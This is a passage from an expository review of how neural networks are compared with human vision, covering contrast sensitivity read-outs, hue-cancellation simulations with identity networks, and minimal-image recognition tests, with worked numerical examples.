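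This design has two strengths. The classifier never trained on gratings, so it could not learn the human curve from the test stimuli. It is also linear, and a linear rule applied to raw pixels can't compare contrasts in general, because the light and dark stripes of a grating cancel in a weighted sum when their position varies. The classifier therefore relies on the network's rectified responses to compare contrasts. For the same reason, raw pixels are a weak control, and a copy of the network with random weights is a better one because it also rectifies.

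However, even a linear classifier can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a layer has three groups of units, tuned to gratings of 1, 4 and 16 cycles per degree, and each group responds equally strongly to its own frequency. A read-out that weights all units equally gives a flat curve. If a classifier learns weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.25 for the three groups, because those weights work best for comparing photographs, the curve from the same layer is band-pass. Cai and colleagues argue more generally that a classifier trained to compare contrast introduces a bias. They also direct this objection at the autoencoder study, but that study used no classifier, so it does not apply. They further object that such studies take the CSF to describe both faint and strong patterns, which contrast constancy shows to be wrong. The classifier was trained on photographs, whose contrasts are mostly well above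 threshold, and then tested on faint gratings.

Training the whole network on the detection task can instead bring its contrast sensitivity close to the best possible. In *A Convolutional Neural Network Reaches Optimal Sensitivity for Detecting Some, but Not All, Patterns*, Reith and Wandell (2020) simulated a camera whose only noise comes from the random arrival of photons. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer architecture, to decide whether a grating was present in the camera's image, using a new network and 300,000 examples for each grating at each contrast. They compared it with an ideal observer, a calculation that uses the pattern and the statistics of the noise to make the best possible decision. The network's contrast sensitivity was on average 2.86 per cent below the ideal. A support vector machine, which bases its decision on one weighted sum of the pixels, was 63 per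 cent below it.

For a faint grating that fills the sensor, the formula for ideal performance reduces to approximately

d′ = c · m(f) · √(λn/2).

Here d′ measures how well the observer tells images with the grating from images without it, c is the contrast, m(f) is the fraction of the contrast that survives the lens, λ is the average number of photons per pixel and n is the number of pixels. With about 300 photons on each of 238 × 238 pixels, the square root is about 2,900. Reith and Wandell defined threshold as d′ = 1.5. A very coarse grating would reach it at a contrast of about 0.0005, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1,900. Since m(f) only decreases with frequency, the ideal curve does not fall at low frequencies. A network that matches this curve has learned the limits of the lens and the sensor, but the match is not evidence for or against a preference for middle frequencies.

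Reith and Wandell measured what an architecture can learn to detect, although ResNet-18's sensitivity to some complex textures was still up to five times below the ideal. Akbarinia and colleagues measured what a small classifier can extract from a network trained for another task. If they had trained the classifier on gratings at every contrast, or used a deep network as the classifier, their results would have been closer to Reith and Wandell's, and the human-like shape of the sensitivity curve might have disappeared even for a layer that had lost little information.

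### Distances between responses

A third group of methods involves no training. The experimenter shows the network a uniform field and then a grating, and uses the difference between its two sets of responses as a measure of the grating's visibility. An early example, *Human perception in computer vision* (2017), used the mean absolute change in the responses of VGG-19, an object classifier. With faint gratings, the change was largest at middle frequencies. With strong gratings, it varied much less with frequency in the final layers, which resembles contrast constancy.

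Cai and colleagues applied a distance to foundation models, large networks trained on huge image collections for use in many tasks. They compared F_T, the list of responses to the test image, with F_R, the list for the reference, by the angle between them:

S_ac = (1/π) · arccos( F_T · F_R / (‖F_T‖ ‖F_R‖) ).

A value of 0 means that the lists point in the same direction. The angle ignores their lengths, and this can change which pattern counts as visible. Suppose two units respond to the uniform field with (10, 0). One pattern changes the responses to (13, 0) and another to (10, 3). The Euclidean distance is 3 in both cases, so the patterns are equally visible by that measure. The first pattern is invisible by the angle (S_ac = 0), while the second is not (S_ac is about 0.09).

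Cai and colleagues tried several distances, including the Euclidean one, and chose the angle because its results agreed best with human data. This choice biased the comparison towards a match, so it strengthens their conclusion that there was a mismatch, at least for the distances they tried.

They showed the models filtered noise and Gabor patches, which are gratings that fade towards the edges, at contrasts down to 0.001. They altered the models to accept fractional pixel values, because rounding in ordinary 8-bit images often changes the contrast by more than the human detection threshold. At mid-grey, a pattern that alternates between two neighbouring 8-bit levels has a contrast of about 0.008, while a sensitivity of 200 corresponds to a threshold contrast of 0.005.

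If a model shared the human CSF, the angle would have the same value at every point along the human threshold curve and would rise with contrast. To score this, the researchers multiplied the human threshold at each frequency by factors between 0.5 and 2 and calculated the rank correlation between the factor and the angle. No model showed the human pattern. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, and the compression stage of Stable Diffusion were both broadly band-pass, but Stable Diffusion's sensitivity fell much more steeply at low frequencies than people's does. OpenCLIP, trained to match images with captions, and SAM-2, trained to outline objects, responded irregularly across frequencies. The colour curves were less regular than the luminance curves and did not shift towards lower frequencies as human ones do. The researchers also tested ColorVideoVDP, a video-quality measure that explicitly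 models human vision, using its quality score in place of the angle. It scored better than the other models on almost all the detection tests.

The same read-out agreed much better with human data on contrast masking, in which a visible background pattern makes a similar pattern harder to detect. Some versions of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP matched the human masking data at least as well as ColorVideoVDP did. Both models also showed partial contrast constancy, so the angle does capture something about what they represent. Cai and colleagues suggest that models learn masking because natural images are full of overlapping textures, whereas barely visible patterns on uniform backgrounds are rare. If so, the CSFs may be irregular partly because every detection test measured the change from a blank field, which is an unusual image for these models.

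All these methods also need an assumed viewing distance, because a network's input is measured in pixels rather than degrees of visual angle. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, so a human peak at 2 to 4 cycles per degree corresponds to stripes that repeat every 15 to 30 pixels. They acknowledge that this choice is arbitrary and can shift the results along the frequency axis. At 30 pixels per degree, for example, the same network would peak at half the frequency. A network's peak frequency is therefore weak evidence by itself. The difference between its luminance and colour curves is better evidence, because both curves shift together.

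### Questions put to multimodal models

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, object that every classifier or distance measure adds one of the experimenter's assumptions to the network. They instead used the written replies of multimodal (vision-language) models. On each trial, the model saw an image of filtered noise and had to answer yes or no to a question such as "Is there a pattern on the image?" The noise covered frequencies up to 32 cycles per degree, with 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8. For every combination of frequency, contrast and wording, the researchers used ten different noise images and recorded the proportion of yes answers.

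They fitted these proportions with a Weibull function,

P(c) = 1 − exp(−(c/α)^β),

where P(c) is the probability of a yes at contrast c, α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P(c) = 0.5. With α = 0.1 and β = 2, this requires (c/0.1)² = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so c = 0.1 × √0.693 ≈ 0.083. The sensitivity at that frequency is 1/0.083, or about 12.

The researchers averaged each model's curve over 25 wordings of the question. They then compared it with a standard human contrast sensitivity function (CSF) using the correlation, which measures similarity of shape, and the root mean square error, which also reflects differences in absolute sensitivity.

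| Model | Error in units of sensitivity | Correlation with human CSF |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5VL (3B) | 131.6 | 0.86 |
| InternVL 2.5 (8B) | 131.6 | 0.84 |
| Magma (8B) | 131.2 | 0.76 |
| InternVL 2.5 (4B) | 125.2 | 0.69 |
| InternVL 3 (2B) | 125.3 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B) | 109.8 | 0.54 |
| InternVL 3 (8B) | 126.4 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 2.5VL (7B) | 130.6 | 0.31 |

The two models whose sensitivity curves have the most humanlike shapes also share the largest error. Models mostly had too little sensitivity at low frequencies, and some had too much at high ones. The journal version, *Contrast sensitivity in multimodal large language models* (2026), keeps the conclusion that some models resemble people in the shape or the scale of the curve, but none in both. Model size does not explain the pattern, because the smaller Qwen model has the highest correlation and the larger one has the lowest.

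The contrast scale may have been too coarse for a fair test of absolute sensitivity. With 160 evenly spaced levels between 0 and 0.8, the lowest nonzero contrast is about 0.005, which is the threshold of an observer with a sensitivity of 200. A model with human sensitivity at the best frequencies would have switched its answer from no to yes between the first levels of the scale, leaving almost no data on the slope.

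### Sensitivity and willingness to say yes

A yes depends on two things, how strong the evidence for a pattern is and how much evidence the observer requires. Psychophysicists separate them by including blank trials. The hit rate is the proportion of yes answers when a pattern is present, and the false-alarm rate is the proportion when it is absent. The measure d′, which Reith and Wandell also used for their networks, combines the two:

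d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate),

where Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve.

Suppose a cautious observer and a liberal one look at the same faint pattern. The cautious observer says yes on 69 per cent of pattern trials and 31 per cent of blank trials, and the liberal observer says yes on 93 per cent of pattern trials and 69 per cent of blank trials. The cautious observer's d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1, and the liberal observer's is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so they see the pattern equally well. However, an experimenter who counted only yes answers to patterns would give the liberal observer a much lower threshold.

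The Weibull function that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues fitted makes no allowance for this, because it equals zero at zero contrast and so assumes that a model never reports a pattern in a blank image. A common remedy adds a false-alarm rate γ:

P(c) = γ + (1 − γ)(1 − exp(−(c/α)^β)).

If the model in the earlier example also said yes to 30 per cent of blanks, it would reach 50 per cent yes answers at a contrast of 0.058 instead of 0.083. Its apparent sensitivity would rise from 12 to 17 even though α and β stayed the same. The stimuli included zero contrast, so γ can be estimated for every model and wording.

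In a two-alternative forced choice, the observer compares two images and picks the one with more evidence for a pattern. A general tendency to say yes affects both images, so it cancels out. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed noise, both observers above would choose correctly 76 per cent of the time. Some bias can remain, because an observer may still favour the first or left-hand image. Presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes most of that effect. The same test works with any multimodal model that accepts two images, and it would bring the method closer to that of Akbarinia and colleagues without requiring a trained classifier.

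### How the wording changes the curve

Ten of the 25 questions varied the noun, ten varied the adjective, using words such as "visible" or "noticeable", and five varied the word order. The estimated sensitivity depended strongly on the wording, though more in some models than others. The InternVL 2.5 models changed their answers most often, and LLaVA 1.5 was among the more stable. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign of limited linguistic robustness.

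Some of the questions differ in meaning, however, because they ask whether there is "a noise", "a motif" or "a design" on the image. All the stimuli were noise, so a person might reasonably say yes to the first and no to the other two. The five changes of word order are a cleaner test of robustness, since they keep the meaning almost constant. Stable answers can also mislead, because a model that always said yes would be perfectly consistent whatever the image showed. Calculating d′ separately for each wording would show whether a new noun changes how well the model separates patterns from blanks or only how often it says yes.

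Verbal questioning therefore still has a read-out problem, although the read-out is now part of the model itself, the language component that translates visual responses into words. Wording effects belong in the measurement if the aim is to predict what a user will get from the model, but they are a source of error in claims about what the visual component can detect.

The same study also tested CLIP and SigLIP2, which compare images with captions but cannot converse. The researchers checked whether each image was closer to a caption such as "an image with a pattern" or one such as "a flat image". Both captions describe the same image, so a general preference for one of them still shifts the threshold. Both models had much flatter and higher curves than the conversational models. Cai and colleagues had found an irregular curve for OpenCLIP, which learns in the same way as CLIP, when they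 read its image responses directly. The two tests used different trained models and partly different stimuli, so this is only a hint that the read-out caused the difference.

### The same networks with several read-outs

Isolating the effect of the read-out requires keeping the network fixed. Vila-Tomás and colleagues did this in the supplement to their paper, calculating the CSFs of three networks at every layer with six read-out strategies. For a network of four stages, with one measurement per stage, this gives 24 luminance curves for a single set of weights. They present the comparison as evidence that the layer and the read-out both affect the result, and as a guide for choosing them.

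The main analysis uses one of these combinations, the Euclidean distance at the last layer, for noise patterns with a contrast of 0.05. Even with the read-out fixed, the networks differ sharply. BioMultiLayer, whose parameters come largely from experiments on human vision, has a band-pass luminance curve that peaks around 4 cycles per degree and lower, basically low-pass colour curves. PerceptNet, trained to predict how people rate distorted images, has band-pass curves for both luminance and colour, and it responds far more to yellow-blue patterns than to luminance patterns. Bio-U-Net has the same kind of encoder but was trained to label the objects in street scenes and other images, and its luminance curve keeps rising with frequency.

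On luminance alone, two of the three networks have a humanlike shape, and the colour curves then rule out PerceptNet. BioMultiLayer's success is informative but limited, because its designers had fitted much of it to human data, although not directly to these curves. The single contrast of 0.05 is also above human threshold over much of the frequency range, so the test is valid only if the response at that contrast can stand in for a threshold. It can for a network whose responses grow in proportion to contrast. But if responses saturate at different rates for different frequencies, the ranking of the frequencies can change with the contrast chosen.

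### Whether networks match the human curve "faithfully"

Akbarinia and colleagues found humanlike contrast sensitivity curves for luminance and colour in networks with many architectures and tasks, and this breadth is the main support for the word "faithfully". The classifier they used had never trained on gratings. Li and colleagues found similar curves with a different method, and both studies found that denoising helps. They agree less on autoencoding. Akbarinia and colleagues list it among the most favourable tasks, but Li and colleagues found that simple reconstruction through a bottleneck did not produce humanlike curves.

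Results from the 45 models of Cai and colleagues and the eight of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues conflict with those of Akbarinia and colleagues. These studies used different networks as well as a different read-out, so they don't show that the original 240 networks would fail under a different measurement. Large models trained on captions or unlabelled images may have less humanlike sensitivity than older ones. But the same disagreement would appear if the trained classifier produces part of the curve. Running Akbarinia and colleagues' classifier on DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and calculating the angle in their best denoising networks, would distinguish between these explanations.

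The claim is too strong on present evidence. For many trained networks, a simple rule learned on photographs can derive a band-pass curve for luminance and low-pass curves for colour from the network's responses. This is a substantial finding about what information those networks contain and in what form. A faithful model would also need to show the curve without a rule fitted to contrast, show it at a plausible absolute level, and lose it at high contrast as people do. No general-purpose network in these studies meets all these conditions.

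Besides comparing a measured curve with human data, researchers can check whether it predicts the network's own behaviour, as it should. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested this by removing one band of frequencies at a time from photographs, or adding noise in one band, while keeping the overall distortion constant. In the two InternVL 3 models whose results they show, classification accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the yes/no answers had indicated the highest sensitivity, even though the models' curves correlate only moderately with the human CSF (0.59 and 0.37). The same check would work for a classifier or a distance measure, and it could help researchers choose between read-outs that give different curves for one network.

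## Hue cancellation: a human experiment that a trivial network passes

In contrast sensitivity experiments, the same network can give different curves depending on the read-out. Hue cancellation, a classic experiment on human colour vision, has the opposite problem. Very different colour codes all give the same humanlike curves, and so does a network that leaves its input unchanged.

### How Jameson and Hurvich measured colour channels

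The human eye has three types of cone, the light-sensitive cells of daytime vision. L, M and S cones respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths, respectively. Two lights with different spectra look identical if each type of cone responds equally to both. People see bluish greens and reddish yellows but never a reddish green or a yellowish blue, so in 1878 Ewald Hering proposed that vision has a red-green process and a yellow-blue process, each with two opposite states. In later versions of the theory, each process is an opponent channel, which subtracts some cone signals from others.

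Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich set out to measure these channels in 1955. According to York University's *Hue Cancellation Method*, they first found each observer's unique hues, the red, green, yellow and blue that look unmixed. The observer then looked at a spectral light, which has a single wavelength, and cancelled one of its hues by adding light of the opposite hue. If the spectral light was orange, the observer added green until no redness remained. The mixture then looked yellowish white, and the observer cancelled the yellow with blue light in a separate measurement. For one of the two observers, the cancelling lights had wavelengths of 475 nanometres (blue), 500 (green), 580 (yellow) and 700 (red).

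Jameson and Hurvich plotted the amount of cancelling light against the wavelength of the spectral light. The red-green curve shows greenness in the middle of the spectrum and redness at both ends, since violet also looks reddish. The yellow-blue curve shows blueness at short wavelengths and yellowness at long ones.

Larimer, Krantz and Cicerone (1974), in *Opponent-process additivity*, explain why such amounts of cancelling light can count as a channel's sensitivity. Suppose the red-green channel has a response φ that is positive for red, negative for green and zero for lights that look neither, and that its responses to mixed lights add up. Let one unit of the cancelling green produce φ = −1. If the observer needs t units of it to cancel the redness of light a, then φ(a) − t = 0, so the amount of green, t, equals the channel's response to the original light, φ(a).

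### The same experiment with a network that does nothing

Vila-Tomás and colleagues first tested hue cancellation on trained networks. To their surprise, the networks produced humanlike opponent curves even though their colour codes were clearly not human. The training tasks may have led to humanlike colour vision, or the experiment may have forced the result. For the 2023 study, they therefore removed the training and almost everything else.

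In their simulation, the network compares a grey with a mixture of the spectral light and four cancelling lights. An optimisation algorithm looks for the amounts

w*(λ) = argmin over w of ‖ R′(W) − R′(E_λ ⊕ Σ w_c·E_c) ‖.

Here R′ is the network's response, W is a grey with equal energy at all wavelengths, E_λ is the spectral light, E_c are the cancelling lights and ⊕ means physically mixing lights. Since light cannot have negative energy, a negative amount means adding that light to the grey instead, as is usual in colour matching. The network stays fixed, and only the four amounts change.

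The decisive case is the identity network, whose output equals its input: R′ = R. It contains no colour processing, so the only code available is the one in which the experimenter supplies the colours. Vila-Tomás and colleagues tried three:

- digital RGB, the red, green and blue values of an image file, which rise less and less steeply as the light gets stronger;
- the responses of the L, M and S cones, which are all positive and contain no subtraction;
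- an opponent code with one brightness channel, one red-green channel and one yellow-blue channel.

All three networks gave red-green and yellow-blue curves that closely resembled those of Jameson and Hurvich. If hue cancellation measured the colour code, only the third network should have given opponent curves.

*Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo, 2023, preprint) describes some compromises. Digital images cannot represent pure spectral colours, so the researchers used narrow bands of wavelengths on a weak background containing all wavelengths. The optimisation stopped before it reached perfect matches, although the remaining differences were much smaller than the initial ones. The researchers also rescaled the heights of the finished curves to fit the human data as well as possible, so only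 the shapes of the curves, including the wavelengths at which they change sign, are evidence of a match.

### How the cancelling lights produce the curves

A small made-up example shows where the opponent curves come from. Each light has three cone responses (L, M, S), and it is grey if all three are equal. The cancelling lights are red (1, 0, 0), green (0, 1, 1), yellow (1, 1, 0) and blue (0, 0, 1). Red and green together make grey, as do yellow and blue.

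An orange light produces the responses (3, 2, 0). Adding one unit of green gives (3, 3, 1), and adding two units of blue gives (3, 3, 3), which is grey. The orange light therefore scores +1 for red and +2 for yellow. For any light, the red-green score in this example is L − M and the yellow-blue score is M − S. These are opponent curves, although nothing in the network subtracts one cone signal from another. The subtraction comes from measuring how much of each light is needed to make the three responses equal.

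We can keep the same network and the red and green lights but replace yellow and blue with a yellowish green (0, 1, 0) and a purple (1, 0, 1), which also make grey together. The red-green score then becomes L − S.

| Test light | Cone responses (L, M, S) | Red-green score, original lights | Yellow-blue score, original lights | Red-green score after replacing yellow and blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
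| Violet | (1, 0, 3) | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Blue-green | (0, 2, 3) | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| Orange | (3, 2, 0) | +1 | +2 | +3 |

With the original lights, the red-green scores have the human pattern of red at both ends and green in the middle. After the replacement, violet loses its redness, even though the red and green lights are unchanged.

Vila-Tomás and colleagues describe this as a change of basis, which means expressing the same colour as a mixture of different ingredients. The new amounts are

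R*(E_λ) = M · R(E_λ),

where M is the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the codes of the new ingredients. Two ingredients lie along the directions set by the pairs of cancelling lights, and the third is white. Inverting a matrix of positive numbers usually produces some negative ones, and these give the curves their opposite signs.

The real lights are slightly less convenient than those in the example, because the 475 and 580 nanometre lights can be mixed to make an approximate grey, but the 500 and 700 nanometre lights make a yellow. Turning the 500 nanometre green into grey requires a purple that does not exist in the spectrum. The researchers therefore calculated an auxiliary magenta from the blue and red lights and used it to combine the four amounts into two curves. They did this after the matching, so it did not affect the matches.

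They then repeated the simulation with a grid of other cancelling lights, again using identity networks and all three colour codes. Each point on the grid needed 50 matches, one per wavelength. The error relative to the human curves generally grew as the lights moved away from the classical ones used by Jameson and Hurvich, with some smaller dips elsewhere. In some cases the lowest error was not exactly at the classical lights, but the difference was always very small. The change-of-basis formula is much quicker to calculate, so the researchers could use it to search the spectrum finely. Its two best solutions were the same set of lights, the classical ones.

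### What an exact match can reveal

More complex networks can give the same result as the identity network. Let R(a) be the cone responses to light a, and let g be the function a network computes from them. If g is one-to-one, so that different cone responses always give different outputs, then g(R(a)) = g(R(b)) exactly when R(a) = R(b). If some mixture matches the grey perfectly, that mixture brings the distance to zero in every such network, however the network codes colour. In the example, taking the square root of each response changes (3, 3, 3) to (1.73, 1.73, 1.73), but the three numbers are still equal and the required lights are the same. This is why the nonlinearity of digital RGB made so little difference.

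Depth makes no difference either, because two uniform images with the same pixel values produce the same responses in every layer of any noiseless network. A humanlike hue-cancellation curve from a deep network is therefore weak evidence of humanlike colour processing.

A match can reveal that a network has lost colour information. Suppose a network keeps only L + M and S. Adding 2.5 units of blue to the orange light (3, 2, 0) gives L + M = 5 and S = 2.5, the same as a grey of (2.5, 2.5, 2.5). The mixture therefore matches grey for the network without any green light, although a person would still see the orange's redness. Exact matches show which colours a system cannot distinguish. They also depend on its sensors. A camera whose sensitivities cannot be calculated from those of the human cones would generally produce different matches. Exact matches cannot show how a system codes the colours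 it does distinguish.

This argument requires the match to be exact, and it often isn't. Suppose the experimenter may add only green to the orange light and must get as close as possible to a grey of (3, 3, 3). In the cone code, the nearest mixture has 2 units of green. In a code consisting of 3(L − M), M − S and S, which amplifies the red-green difference, the nearest mixture has 1.2 units. The code affects the answer because no amount of green brings the distance to zero.

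The simulation avoided this problem by adjusting all four lights together, whereas the human observers adjusted one at a time. Vila-Tomás and colleagues argue that the difference isn't fundamental, because a person could cancel the remaining hue afterwards. That is true if the aim is to reach grey, but matching three numbers with four lights also leaves many exact solutions, and the algorithm could in principle settle on different ones in different codes. When the lights form perfect complementary pairs, these solutions differ only by balanced amounts that leave the hue unchanged, so a suitable calculation of the two curves removes the difference.

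Noise weakens the argument in another way. In a noisy network, a range of inputs counts as a match, and the width of that range depends on how the network codes its input. If a unit's response is the square root of its input and the smallest reliable difference in response is 0.1, an input of 25 has to change by about 1 for the change to be detected, while an input of 100 has to change by about 2. The spread of repeated matches therefore contains information about coding that their average may not. Vila-Tomás and colleagues expect moderate noise to change the average curves only slightly.

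The argument also assumes that the two stimuli appear in the same context. Larimer and colleagues point out that a normally yellow or colourless light will look greenish on a reddish surround. When the contexts differ, the network computes g₁ for one light and g₂ for the other, so equal outputs no longer imply equal cone responses. This makes matching useful for studying colour illusions, because the physical difference between two lights that look the same measures the effect of the surround.

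### The observer's own standard

In the simulation, the experimenter provides a grey to match. Jameson and Hurvich's observers had no reference and judged for themselves when a light was neither reddish nor greenish. Vila-Tomás and colleagues treat this difference as minor, since people already know what a colourless light looks like and a network could derive a grey from the average colour of natural images. But a grey does not specify which lights are neither reddish nor greenish, because yellow and blue lights can also be neither.

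*Colour Constancy Across the Life Span* describes the lights judged "neither" as a plane in the three-dimensional space of cone responses. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the weights of the L, M and S signals in the red-green channel. Larimer and colleagues explain that, if responses are additive, changing the cancelling light affects only the scale of the measured curve. A human observer keeps the same plane whatever the cancelling light. The identity network has no plane of its own and takes its axes from the lights, so changing them in the simulation altered the curve's shape.

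Larimer and colleagues tested whether human judgements add up in this way. Five practised observers judged whether brief flashes looked reddish or greenish. The yellow and blue wavelengths that looked neither stayed almost constant when luminance changed by a factor of 10 to 100, and mixtures of those yellows and blues also looked neither. Only two observers showed reliable shifts with luminance, all under 5 nanometres. These results rule out some coding schemes, such as one that applies a compressive power function to each cone signal before subtracting. More than one scheme remains possible, because replacing φ with any function h(φ) that is zero only when φ is zero gives the same neutral lights.

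The yellow-blue results are harder for a trivial network to reproduce. In *Relating cone signals to color appearance*, Knoblauch and Shevell changed the excitation of one cone type while holding the other two constant. In the yellow-blue judgements, the S-cone signal sometimes opposed the L and M signals and sometimes reinforced them. An exact match to a fixed grey follows the simple addition of lights, so the identity network cannot produce this reversal. Human hue-cancellation data can therefore contain information about neural processing, even though the overall shape of the 1955 curves is poor evidence for it.

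In a network, an experimenter could make the test more informative by cancelling the response of one unit at a time. A unit that computes L − M gives a response of 1 to the orange light (3, 2, 0), and adding green light of intensity 1 brings the response to zero. The same green light still cancels the response if the unit then applies a nonlinear function that maps zero to zero. A unit that responds only to L gives a response of 3, which no added light can reduce. The single-unit test can therefore distinguish an opponent unit from a plain receptor, while matching all three responses cannot.

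### What the result means for human vision

Vila-Tomás and colleagues conclude that the classical curves cannot prove that opponent channels exist, because colour mixing and the choice of lights are enough to explain the curves. An older objection was that measurements with single wavelengths may not predict the appearance of mixed lights if vision is nonlinear. The new objection does not depend on nonlinearity, because the identity network's cone code is linear and still gives opponent curves. Vila-Tomás and colleagues do not claim that the experiment produces the unique hues. The best agreement occurs when the cancelling lights lie in the directions of the unique hues, so human judgements entered the simulation through the choice of lights.

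This conclusion refutes the claim that opponent curves require opponent coding, since one counterexample is enough. It counts less against a weaker reading, in which the curves describe people's judgements of redness, greenness, yellowness and blueness but not how neurons produce them. Colour scientists disagree about how much those judgements show. *Hue opponency* (1997) defends the classical theory, arguing that hue cancellation supports both the uniqueness of the four hues and their arrangement in opposite pairs, and that complicated recordings from cells do not refute this experience.

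Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson (2022), in *Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture*, are more sceptical. They follow John Mollon and Gabriele Jordan, who called hue cancellation "only an extension of the basic determination of the unique hues". On this view, the experiment assumes that the four hues are special, so it cannot show that they are. Conway and colleagues asked 58 Tsimane' people in the Bolivian Amazon and 21 English speakers to choose, from an array of coloured chips, the one that was least red and least green. The English speakers chose from a small group of yellow chips, while the Tsimane' choices were spread much more widely. Tsimane' who also spoke Spanish, and so had a word for yellow, made similar choices to the other Tsimane'.

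If the plane of "neither" lights is partly learned, it is less likely to be the direct output of a fixed channel in the visual system. But the test differed from hue cancellation in that participants chose among printed colours instead of adjusting a light. The Tsimane' also varied more in choosing the best examples of red and green, so some of the spread may reflect how they understood the two words or the task. Even Larimer and colleagues' own observers needed many hours of practice to detect traces of redness and greenness reliably.

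As with the cancellation curves, receptors explained much of colour afterimages, another textbook sign of later opponent processing. In *The non-opponent nature of colour afterimages*, observers matched the colours they saw after a strongly coloured patch had disappeared. The matches were close to what adaptation in the cones would produce. They did not follow Hering's pairs, and for six of eight patches they also differed significantly from the opposite colours predicted by subtracting cone signals.

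The identity network does not affect the separate evidence from cell recordings. In the 1960s, physiologists found cells that respond to differences between cone signals, and Vila-Tomás and colleagues regard such recordings as the strongest evidence of opponent coding in the brain. But cells that subtract cone signals are not necessarily the channels for red-green and yellow-blue appearance. *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision* warns that researchers often confuse the two, and notes that the unique hues only roughly match the wavelengths that isolate the known cone-opponent pathways. *Cone opponent functional domains in primary visual cortex combine signals* reports that circuits in V1 combine the two kinds of cone-opponent signal by rules that studies of colour appearance had predicted. This would link cells to perceived hue, although Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026),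 in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, still describe the neural mechanisms as not fully understood.

### When matching gives the better answer

Copying a human procedure can be the right choice, although hue cancellation could suggest otherwise. An example is the spectral-sensitivity test that Vila-Tomás and colleagues use to compare literal and idealised tests. Suppose a unit's response is r = (S·E)^0.5, where S is its sensitivity to a wavelength and E is the energy of the light. At the reference wavelength S = 1, and at the test wavelength S = 0.5.

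Matching the test light to a reference light with E = 1 requires (0.5·E)^0.5 = 1, so E = 2 and the measured sensitivity is 1/2 = 0.5, which is correct. The idealised version starts from darkness and uses E = 1 for both lights. The response to the test light is then 0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.71, so the unit appears 41 per cent more sensitive than it is. The relative error grows as sensitivity falls. A true value of 0.1 appears as 0.32, and a true value of 0.01 appears as 0.1. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the unit is less selective for wavelength than a human channel.

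The experimenter can repair the idealised test by changing the reference. If a constant background gives the unit an input of 100, its response is 10. Adding the reference light raises the response to √101 ≈ 10.050, and adding the test light raises it to √100.5 ≈ 10.025. The test light's increase is half the reference light's (a ratio of 0.50), because the response curve is almost straight over such a small range. The experimenter could also measure how the response grows with energy at one wavelength and use that to correct the measurements at other wavelengths. Both repairs use equal-energy lights and avoid searching for a match at every wavelength.

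Matching has two limits. If the unit has reached its maximum response, many energies match equally well. If it is an opponent unit, no amount of red light will produce the response it gives to green, so the experimenter has to cancel that response with a second light instead.

For the square-root unit, matching removes the effect of the response function and leaves S, the quantity the experimenter wanted to measure. In the simulated hue cancellation, matching makes all three receptor signals equal and so removes the effect of all the network's later processing, which the experiment was supposed to reveal.

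## Object recognition: when the same images do not make the same test

In hue cancellation, copying the human procedure hid the network's colour code. The more common mistake in object recognition is to show a network the pictures that people saw, ask for the same labels, and treat any difference in the answers as a difference in vision. A picture can be easy for one observer and very hard for another for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) examines three comparisons of this kind: minimal images, closed contours, and judgements of whether two shapes are the same.

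### Crops at the edge of human recognition

In *Atoms Of Recognition In Human And Computer Vision* (2016), Ullman, Assif and colleagues looked for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise. They started with ten greyscale photographs, each of a different kind of object, and made a tree of ever smaller patches from each. Every patch led to five more, four made by cropping it by a fifth towards each of its corners and one by lowering its resolution by a fifth. About 14,000 online workers viewed 3,553 patches with no time limit. Each person saw only one patch from each photograph, because someone who has already seen a whole horse will recognise its leg.

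A minimal recognisable configuration is a patch that at least half of viewers recognise, although fewer than half recognise any one of its descendants, which are slightly reduced versions of the patch. Recognition often drops abruptly between the two. *Minimal Images Class*, a set of lecture slides by Ullman, shows a patch that 93 per cent of people recognised and a descendant that only 3 per cent did. In another pair, recognition fell from 79 per cent to zero. The largest drop from a minimal patch to a descendant averaged 57 percentage points across all minimal patches.

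Ullman and colleagues then gave the patches to five computer models, including a deep convolutional network and HMAX, a model of the brain's object-recognition pathway. None reproduced the drop. The recognition gap, which is the recognition rate for a minimal patch minus the rate for its reduced version, was 0.71 for people and 0.14 for the models. (The human figure is higher than 0.57, probably because it leaves out the less clear-cut pairs.) Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that the models lacked. They suspected top-down processing, in which a first guess about the object guides a closer interpretation of the details.

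### The same search with a network as the observer

Funke and colleagues objected that the search had picked crops at the limit of human recognition and then tested machines on those crops. In a made-up example, people's recognition rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when a crop shrinks from 30 pixels across to 24, and a network's rate falls just as sharply between 60 pixels and 48. On the 30- and 24-pixel crops, people have a gap of 0.8, while the network has a gap of zero because both crops are far too small for it. On the 60- and 48-pixel crops, the result is reversed. A small gap on crops chosen for one observer is therefore no evidence that another observer's recognition lacks a sharp drop at a different size.

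To find the network's own drop, they repeated the search with BagNet-33, a variant of the 50-layer object classifier ResNet-50 whose units each take in at most 33 by 33 pixels. Standard networks can't easily handle images that small. The search began with the whole photograph. As long as the network gave the correct class a probability of at least 0.5, the program cropped the image or lowered its resolution, then continued from whichever version scored highest. It stopped when every further reduction brought the probability below 0.5.

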